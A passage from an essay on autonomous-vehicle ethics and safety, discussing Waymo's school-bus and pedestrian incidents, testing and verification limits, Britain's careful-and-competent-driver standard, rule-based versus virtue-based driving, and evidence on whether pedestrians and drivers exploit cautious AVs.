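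One of them had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

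Adding or reordering traffic rules would not have prevented this, because the car applied the right rule to a wrong fact. The person answering remotely made the immediate mistake, but the designers had decided how much weight such an answer should have. A careful driver who could see the stop arms would not drive on even if someone in another state said there weren't any.

Five other cars passed the same bus. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers break school-bus laws 42 million times a year. These figures don't show whether human drivers or Waymo's cars break the law more often, because we don't know how often each meets a stopped school bus. But they do show that an AV would learn to break school-bus laws if it simply copied the drivers around it.

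### A child outside a school

A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 raises a harder question about judgement. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road, causing minor injuries. It happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby (NHTSA, 2026). According to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the child had got out of the last of five queuing vehicles and crossed quickly between it and a large Chevrolet. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when it braked.

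Suppose she had appeared five metres ahead, and the car took half a second to react and then braked at 7 m/s². From 17 mph it would need about eight metres to stop and would hit her at about 14 mph. From 10 mph it would stop in less than four metres. A driver who noticed the queue, the guard and the children would have had reason to expect someone to run out. The preliminary findings do not establish whether a careful driver would have slowed to 10 mph. If one would have, the car showed poor judgement even if it kept to the speed limit.

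An engineer could respond with a rule that cars should drive at 10 mph past queues outside schools at drop-off time. This rule would cover this street, but not a queue outside a swimming pool. The rule "Drive slowly wherever children may appear" covers both, but the car then has to recognise such places for itself.

Waymo's cars had a reasonable rule for dark signals when the power failed in San Francisco. Requesting confirmation would have been sensible for one car, but many sent requests at once. The design reflected poor judgement about a fleet, which nobody could have detected by watching one car at one junction.

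### What learned driving gains and what it hides

Gaps like these are one reason to let a car learn from examples. In an end-to-end system, a neural network turns sensor readings into a trajectory without separate, hand-designed stages for perception, prediction and planning. The network can use cues that a modular design might discard, such as the angle of a pedestrian's shoulders, without engineers having to specify each one. In some of Chang and colleagues' near-accident scenes, the learned policy followed the rules better than the conventional planner did.

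The disadvantage of learned driving is that nobody can look up which rule the network followed. Jian and colleagues blame learned driving for many AVs' trouble following traffic law, because such systems pick up behaviour from data without any equivalent of the knowledge exam that human drivers must pass. A network trained on ordinary traffic might learn that cars seldom cross a double line without learning that crossing is prohibited, a difference that would appear only when crossing was convenient.

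When engineers cannot inspect the reasoning, they have to rely more on tests. If a car makes a given mistake with probability *p* at each encounter, the chance of seeing no mistake in *n* independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≈ 3/p

encounters without a mistake. For a limit of one illegal pass in 10,000 school buses, that means about 30,000 buses. The encounters also have to resemble those the car will meet later, in all kinds of weather and on all kinds of road.

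An update may invalidate earlier tests. Waymo's August change to prediction had a side effect on how its cars handled school buses. In a modular system, engineers could at least trace the fault to two conflicting features. Retraining an end-to-end network could change behaviour anywhere, so testers would have less basis for deciding which tests to repeat.

Mathematical proof is an alternative to repeated testing, but so far a limited one. Manas and colleagues describe a method that checks whether small changes to the input could alter the output of a system that combines neural networks with logic. The method is approximate because the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. It could show that a little noise in the image won't make a car miss a school bus's stop arm, but not that the car slows down wherever children are likely to appear,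 because nobody has a formula that identifies such places.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for AVs by describing a kind of driver. A self-driving vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, and the government must publish a statement of safety principles to help decide which vehicles qualify. The principles must aim to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. The wording resembles existing law, under which a driver is careless if their driving falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver.

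The legal standard for good driving looks more like virtue ethics than a rulebook. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, point out that courts have long judged negligence by asking what a "prudent and reasonable man" would do. They find both approaches in the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users. Its rules containing "MUST" state legal requirements, while most of the others use words such as "should" and "take extra care" to describe how a good driver behaves.

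One traffic rule can contain both a precise instruction and a vague one. At a stop sign with a solid white line, drivers must stop behind the line and then wait for a safe gap. A program can check the first part from the car's position and speed, but it can check the second only if somebody defines a safe gap. Sartor and colleagues add that such rules may need further rules to represent common sense.

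Their own system, which covers the Code's rules on junctions, uses software monitors to record possible violations in simulated traffic. A separate component later decides whether each one deserves a penalty or falls under an exception. This division makes sense for real cars too, since a monitor can record that a car crossed a stop line while a person decides whether making way for an ambulance excused it. But the system assumes that the car's sensors are correct. In the January school-bus case, a monitor that relied on the remote worker's answer would have recorded no violation.

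The British government is still turning the statutory standard into tests. In 2025 it asked for evidence on what the safety principles should say. It planned to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

Crash statistics are an obvious test, but the standard is a careful and competent driver, not an average one. Suppose human drivers cause two injury crashes per million miles on average, while careful and competent ones cause one. An AV that caused 1.5 would make the roads safer overall but still fall short of the standard. To measure the lower rate, researchers would have to decide which drivers count as careful. They could easily exclude drunk or speeding drivers, but it would be harder to identify those who look properly at every junction.

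Waymo's record might pass such a test. Its rate of injury crashes in American cities is 18% of the benchmark for human drivers, so careful drivers would do better only if they had injury crashes less than about a fifth as often as the average driver. But none of the school-bus incidents in Waymo's recall filing caused a collision, so crash statistics would not have revealed them.

Scenario tests could fill part of the gap. A regulator could roll a football out from behind a parked van, as in the earlier example, and see whether the car slows before a child appears. It could base the pass mark on how experienced drivers respond to the same scene. The details would have to vary and stay secret, or manufacturers could train their cars to recognise the test.

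A human driving test takes less than an hour because examiners can assume a lot about people. Someone who handles roundabouts and crossings well will probably also understand a traffic light that has lost power or a police officer's wave. Software might drive perfectly throughout the same test and still mishandle either situation, so a regulator needs a much wider range of tests, and reports of failures after the car is in service.

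### Designs that combine rules and judgement

Like Gibea and Uszkai, Bench-Capon asks only that a machine behave as an ethical person would. The designers hold the moral theory, and it determines what they build into the machine. Consequentialists give it a measure of good results to maximise, deontologists give it rules, and virtue ethicists give it a procedure for weighing competing values.

Bench-Capon compares the approaches using the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer each agent can work or play, and only those who work have food in winter. A machine that maximised immediate pleasure would play, although everyone would starve if all did the same. To avoid this, Bench-Capon ranks food and physical safety ahead of friendship and personal fulfilment, which favours working.

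It is less decisive in winter, when a worker with spare food must choose between feasting and saving a player who has none. Survival outranks feasting, but giving the food away also rewards the player's choice and deprives the worker of the feast. The same difficulty arises on the road in deciding how much a car should protect someone who caused the danger.

Bench-Capon concludes that the approaches have different strengths and weaknesses and suit different kinds of system. For AVs, judging only behaviour avoids the objection that machines lack feelings and understanding. A ranking of needs also supports putting children's safety above a bus's progress, as Waymo did, but it does not help a car detect whether the stop arm is out.

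Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, also deny that machines make moral decisions. They argue that dignity is not computable and that no set of numbers captures the full context of an action. But a machine's behaviour can still matter morally. They imagine a coffee machine that serves young men but never old women. It has no concept of age or sex, but anyone who watches it long enough can see that it discriminates.

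They therefore want experts to list, before a car goes into service, the morally important features of the places where it will drive, such as the presence of children. The car's software can then balance different people's claims to safety under whichever moral position its designers or society choose. This answers the worry that engineers must settle on one moral theory first, but a virtue ethicist will still object that the list will always be incomplete.

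Geisslinger and colleagues' planner already combines several moral principles in one cost function. Simulations show that this mixture can work, but they do not establish that the weights are right or that the car would detect an unusual danger. If the planner calculates risk only for people it has detected, it may treat the road beside a school bus as empty and safe.

In another design, a learned planner proposes several trajectories, a separate program rejects any that break a rule, and the car stops safely if none remain. Manas and colleagues describe a related planner that looks up the traffic rules for a scene and removes forbidden manoeuvres, such as overtaking in a no-passing zone. The monitor that Jian and colleagues installed in the competition cars identified violations in real time and linked each one to the law. How useful such a check is depends on the kind of failure.

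| Failure | What went wrong | Would a rule check have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Keeping out of the bus's way outranked staying stopped | Yes, if the car recognised the signals |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave a wrong answer | Only if the check did not rely on that answer |
| Santa Monica, 23 January 2026 | The car may have been too fast for the street | Only with a suitable speed rule |
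| San Francisco power cut | Too many cars asked for help at once | No, because rejecting trajectories cannot get a stopped car moving |

A rule check can guarantee some minimum standards without anyone having to explain the network's reasoning. This gives defenders of rules much of what they want, provided that the check has accurate information from a source other than the planner. Good driving above the minimum still depends on the network's judgement, which remains hard to verify.

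### Whether the exceptions run out

NHTSA's inquiry could provide evidence on the remaining dispute. If the later school-bus incidents had only a few causes, and each correction permanently ended one kind of failure, that would suggest that rules can eventually cover the situation. The virtue ethicists' view would look more plausible if new kinds of failure followed each correction just as often per mile. Operators could help by reporting how many new kinds of failure they find per million miles, alongside the total number of failures.

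An experiment could test the same point. One group would write rules for unusual scenes, such as a flooded junction or a funeral procession, without seeing them. Experienced drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would then rate recordings of different AVs in those scenes, without knowing which system was driving. Chang and colleagues' rulebook matched majority preferences almost as well as individual participants did. If the new rules matched people's ratings equally well, there would be little left for unwritten judgement to explain. If they matched much less well, but the raters still agreed with one another, it would mean that people recognise something in good driving that the rule-writers had missed.

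## Whether people take advantage of cautious vehicles

A car that follows fixed, cautious rules is easy for regulators to check and for other people to predict. Millard-Ball used the game of chicken to argue that pedestrians would step out in front of a car they knew would always yield. Mercedes and Volvo similarly feared that people would "bully" cars that were visibly driving themselves. If they are right, strict caution could leave AVs stuck in busy streets.

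Some people who step out in front of an AV are trusting it rather than exploiting it. A pedestrian may cross because she thinks, perhaps correctly, that the car is less likely to hit her than a driver looking at a phone. If there is enough room, her crossing does not delay the car. She exploits the car if there is too little room and she relies on it to brake. People who harass AVs have a different aim. Those who put orange cones on robotaxis' bonnets, a prank that SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) mentions, save no time by doing so.

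### Pedestrians around shuttles and robotaxis

Surveys give the prediction some support. In an Australian questionnaire summarised in *Wait or cross?* (2026), 493 people reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of AVs than in front of human drivers. They also considered these crossings less risky in front of AVs and trusted AVs more, so their answers could reflect trust in AVs, a willingness to exploit their caution, or both. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted AVs more were also more willing to cross.

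People on real streets have been more careful. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) analysed 22 hours of video from driverless shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The shuttles had run for roughly four months in each town before filming began, so local people had had time to learn how they behaved. Pedestrians and cyclists generally left as much space as they could. Risky behaviour was more common where the street was too narrow for this, and some cyclists rode close beside a shuttle instead of letting it pass. Camara and Fox cite the study as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of AVs, but its main finding suggests the opposite.

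In *Evaluating unsignalized crosswalk safety in the age of autonomous vehicles* (2025), Avignone, Bassani and colleagues filmed a crossing without signals near an Italian hospital, where pedestrians met both ordinary traffic and two automated shuttles. They calculated how soon each pedestrian and vehicle would have collided if neither had changed speed or direction, and counted anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. The more severe conflicts were more common with human drivers. This does not rule out pedestrians taking advantage of the shuttles, because a slow shuttle that brakes early will avoid a serious conflict even with someone who steps out on purpose.

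Some pedestrians do the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) reports that people slowed down near AVs that were moving smoothly, probably because they could not tell whether the cars would yield.

Their doubts were reasonable. At one crossing in Oslo, automated shuttles yielded to pedestrians 74% of the time and human drivers did so 69% of the time, according to TØI (2021), the Norwegian transport research institute. At another, both yielded half the time. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that did not stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't, as quoted in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop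 for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*. Millard-Ball's prediction is about cars that always yield, which few pedestrians seem to have encountered.

### Hidden drivers and a very slow car

Experimenters can make a car look driverless by hiding the driver. In one experiment that Madigan and colleagues describe, the driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat. Pedestrians reported seeing nobody at the wheel, but most of them interacted with the car smoothly as long as it behaved predictably. In another, a person behind a dummy steering wheel read a newspaper while the real driver sat on the other side. When the car slowed, pedestrians were less willing to cross if its apparent driver was not paying attention. Neither result suggests that people want to exploit driverless cars, although pedestrians have little time to learn how a car behaves in a brief encounter.

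Participants in Camara and Fox's virtual-reality experiments took great care to avoid a simulated car, and they also preferred one that made decisions quickly. Some of the trouble at crossings may therefore come from cars hesitating rather than yielding too readily.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of the sequential chicken model with a real AV. Each of 27 people walked across the vehicle's path 20 times. The vehicle followed the model's strategy, so it sometimes slowed and sometimes kept going. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger could stop it by releasing a handle. Participants had to take small steps to match its speed.

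The pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide in 572 of the 5,773 recorded moments, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these. That figure is weak evidence of how assertive people are, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. The more useful result is that people became more likely to yield as they got nearer, much as the model predicts. In the best-fitting version of the model, a collision or near miss was only as bad as losing three seconds.

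The car in the experiment did not always yield, so the experiment did not test whether people learn to exploit one that does. But the passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the passenger's reactions and would have been less aggressive if the passenger had not been there to stop the car. So a few people will test a car when they are sure it will stop. These participants may have been acting out of curiosity, since an aborted crossing counted as a failure.

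### Drivers who cut in

The best evidence for the prediction comes from drivers. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo's cars for drivers cutting in ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the AV and 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers.

| | In front of the AV | In front of a human driver |
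|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The difference in the median gap remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases at similar speeds (7.51 metres against 9.25). But the tightest gaps were rarer in front of the AV, which would be surprising if drivers felt free to take any space.

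Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to yield, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and adjusted their sense of what is safe. They think exploitation is more likely because drivers cutting in were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the AV but only 3.8 km/h faster than a human driver. However, a faster car pulls away after cutting in, so it needs less room. The AV also stays further behind the vehicle in front, which leaves spaces that human drivers would have closed.

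Earlier research found that people also follow AVs more closely than they follow human drivers. Trust explains this better than exploitation, because an AV in front does not have to give way to the car behind it.

Users in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also complained that cautious driving let other vehicles cut the robotaxi off. One said that drivers in Wuhan "won't necessarily yield to you", but those drivers may treat everyone that way.

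### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has made its cars drive less cautiously. In June 2025, SFist reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said that when a Waymo car and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo used to always let the other go first, but it is now more likely to take its turn.

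Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because passive ones disrupt traffic. He said Waymo could not have expanded in San Francisco without assertive cars. Another manager, David Margines, argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of other drivers.

This is weaker support for Millard-Ball than it may seem, because a hesitant car can hold up a junction or stop for a parked truck without anyone taking advantage of it. Drivers at four-way stops could have learned that a Waymo would let them go first, but nobody has published a count of how often they took advantage of this.

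The effect of the change is also unclear. Margines said that company data showed the cars had become safer, but SFist had not seen the data. Waymo's crash record remains far better than its human benchmark, but the company has also changed its software in other ways and added new cities, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of this change. Crash figures would also leave out most of the negative effects on pedestrians. One man told Bindley that a Waymo caught him off guard by accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but does not link them to the new driving style.

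### Which games appear in recorded traffic

Game theory can help a planner only if the planner assumes the right kind of game. The game may be simultaneous, in which neither driver sees the other's move before choosing, or leader–follower. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for these kinds of game in 11,879 encounters between vehicles from six traffic datasets, including Waymo's.

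Li and colleagues found pairs of vehicles heading for the same space at about the same time, and kept those in which at least one vehicle clearly changed its speed. They estimated how fast each vehicle would have driven without the other. A driver's response began when the actual speed differed from this estimate by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. If both drivers' responses began within 0.4 seconds of each other, they classed the encounter as concurrent; otherwise, they classed it as sequential. The ranges below show how the results varied among the collections.

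| Type of encounter | Number | Concurrent | Sequential | Only one vehicle changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 6,313 | 45–52% | 41–55% | 0–7% |
| Merging | 3,296 | 44–59% | 34–48% | 1–9% |
| Crossing or opposing paths | 2,270 | 34–55% | 34–53% | 3–13% |

In 80 to 100% of the sequential encounters, the order in which the drivers acted stayed mostly stable.

These figures do not show how often drivers play chicken, because chicken is defined by its payoffs and Li and colleagues measured only timing. Two drivers who slow down together may each be hoping to go first, or each be trying to let the other through, or both be reacting to something further ahead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that timing does not show what drivers want or which strategies they use. Chicken probably describes a minority of these encounters, since more than half were between vehicles following one another in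 a lane, where there is usually no dispute about who goes first. The data include no pedestrians.

Timing is still a problem for a planner that assumes the same game throughout a merge. Suppose an AV starts to merge, assuming that the driver behind will see it move and then brake. In about half of recorded merges, both vehicles changed speed at nearly the same time, so the driver may already be accelerating to close the gap. A better planner would allow for both possibilities, monitor the driver and leave room to abandon the merge. Once one vehicle has clearly gone first, the leader–follower model becomes a safer assumption.

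### Threatening pedestrians with discomfort

If people did start to exploit cautious AVs often, Camara and Fox would have the AV credibly threaten to come uncomfortably close, a milder but more frequent penalty than a collision. Suppose that stepping out in front of an AV saves a pedestrian ten seconds. If she would give up a million seconds to avoid a collision, a one in 100,000 chance of one roughly cancels the gain. So does an even chance of a fright that she would give up twenty seconds to avoid. Over a million such crossings, AVs would hit about ten people under the first policy and frighten about half a million under the second.

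The second policy is clearly better, but there is little evidence it would work. In Soni and Fox's experiment the inferred penalty was three seconds, which would not deter someone who would save ten. They suggest the penalty may partly reflect discomfort at the vehicle's closeness, though participants also knew that a passenger could stop it. A faster car would be more frightening, but a sensor or brake fault would also do more damage. Almost all the participants who met the vehicle at the collision point yielded, and Soni and Fox wonder whether surprise made them freeze, which on a road would leave the pedestrian standing in front of the car.

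In interviews that Madigan and colleagues cite, drivers described making pedestrians yield by refusing to slow down, speeding up or moving towards the middle of the road. A defender of building this behaviour into a fleet could point out that human drivers already do it, but the behaviour is inconsiderate, and the fact that it is common does not justify copying it.

Someone who accepts duties will object that the car uses a person's fear to clear the road. The car would also be punishing people without legal authority, and often the wrong people. The man startled by the accelerating Waymo was on a marked crossing and had not taken advantage of anyone. Camara and Fox see the closest parallel in a Facebook experiment that caused controversy in 2014, in which the company made some users sad by showing them negative news without their consent.

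Duties permit some kinds of pressure. Sounding the horn to warn of a danger the car cannot remove helps the pedestrian, whereas driving close to someone to influence them creates a danger. A car also doesn't threaten anyone by keeping its speed while people wait at the kerb, provided that it brakes if they step out.

In virtue ethics, intimidation is bullying even when nobody gets hurt. But a driver who waits while an endless stream of people crosses, with a full bus behind, is being timid. In a Michigan Public report (2024), Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of design, describes a car taking a middle course by nudging forward at a junction to show that it is about to turn. A considerate driver might do the same, because people learn something useful from the movement even if it doesn't frighten them. That driver would stop nudging on seeing that the person in front was frail or confused.

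A threat would probably most affect people who were not exploiting the car. Madigan and colleagues found that women and older people were already more cautious around the shuttles than men and younger people. A car coming close could persuade an older woman not to cross, even if it barely bothered a confident young man.

### Streets, signals and fines

Street design can reduce the conflict without frightening anyone. In Madigan and colleagues' videos, people kept their distance where they had room to, so wider paths and separate lanes might prevent much of the risky behaviour. Where many people want to cross, a signal can let pedestrians and cars take turns.

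Signals on the car itself seem less promising. According to Waymo (2024), icons on the roof of its cars show pedestrians when the car is yielding. This may help someone who is unsure whether to cross. But in an experiment with a display on the front of a supposedly automated vehicle, most pedestrians still based that decision on the vehicle's distance and speed. An icon also gives people no reason to wait if they already expect the car to stop.

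Fines give pedestrians a reason not to take advantage of cautious vehicles, and unlike a fright from a passing car, they can come with a right of appeal. But enforcing them can require intrusive surveillance. Camara and Fox mention reports that Shenzhen has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers, which involves monitoring everyone to catch a few. Enforcement should also apply to the cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. California was about to change that law.

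Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs leave at least two metres of extra space for drivers who cut in. This would make sudden cut-ins safer but might also encourage more of them. They also ask whether AVs should vary their behaviour slightly, so that drivers cannot rely on them to give way.

### How to test the prediction

A proper test would follow the same streets as people gained experience of AVs that reliably yield. Researchers would count how often a pedestrian with time to wait steps out so close that the vehicle has to brake hard, and compare AVs with human-driven cars at the same speed and distance. If people were learning to exploit AVs, the rate would rise over the months for recognisable AVs but not for unmarked ones, and it would rise most where waits are longest. If people merely trusted AVs, they would accept somewhat shorter gaps without causing more hard braking. Harassment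 would show up as people blocking cars when they weren't trying to get anywhere themselves.

Changes like Waymo's offer a second test. An operator could introduce more assertive software in some districts several months before others. If exploitation is the problem, pedestrians in the first districts should step out less often once they notice the change, while the rate elsewhere should stay the same. It would be strong evidence against the prediction if people who had met reliably yielding cars every day for a year stepped out in front of them no more often than in front of human drivers.

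If 10% of pedestrians step out in front of human-driven cars, researchers would need to observe about 700 pedestrians with each kind of car to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 15% with autonomous cars. They would need more to account for differences between streets, but a robotaxi company's cameras probably record that many pedestrians in a day.
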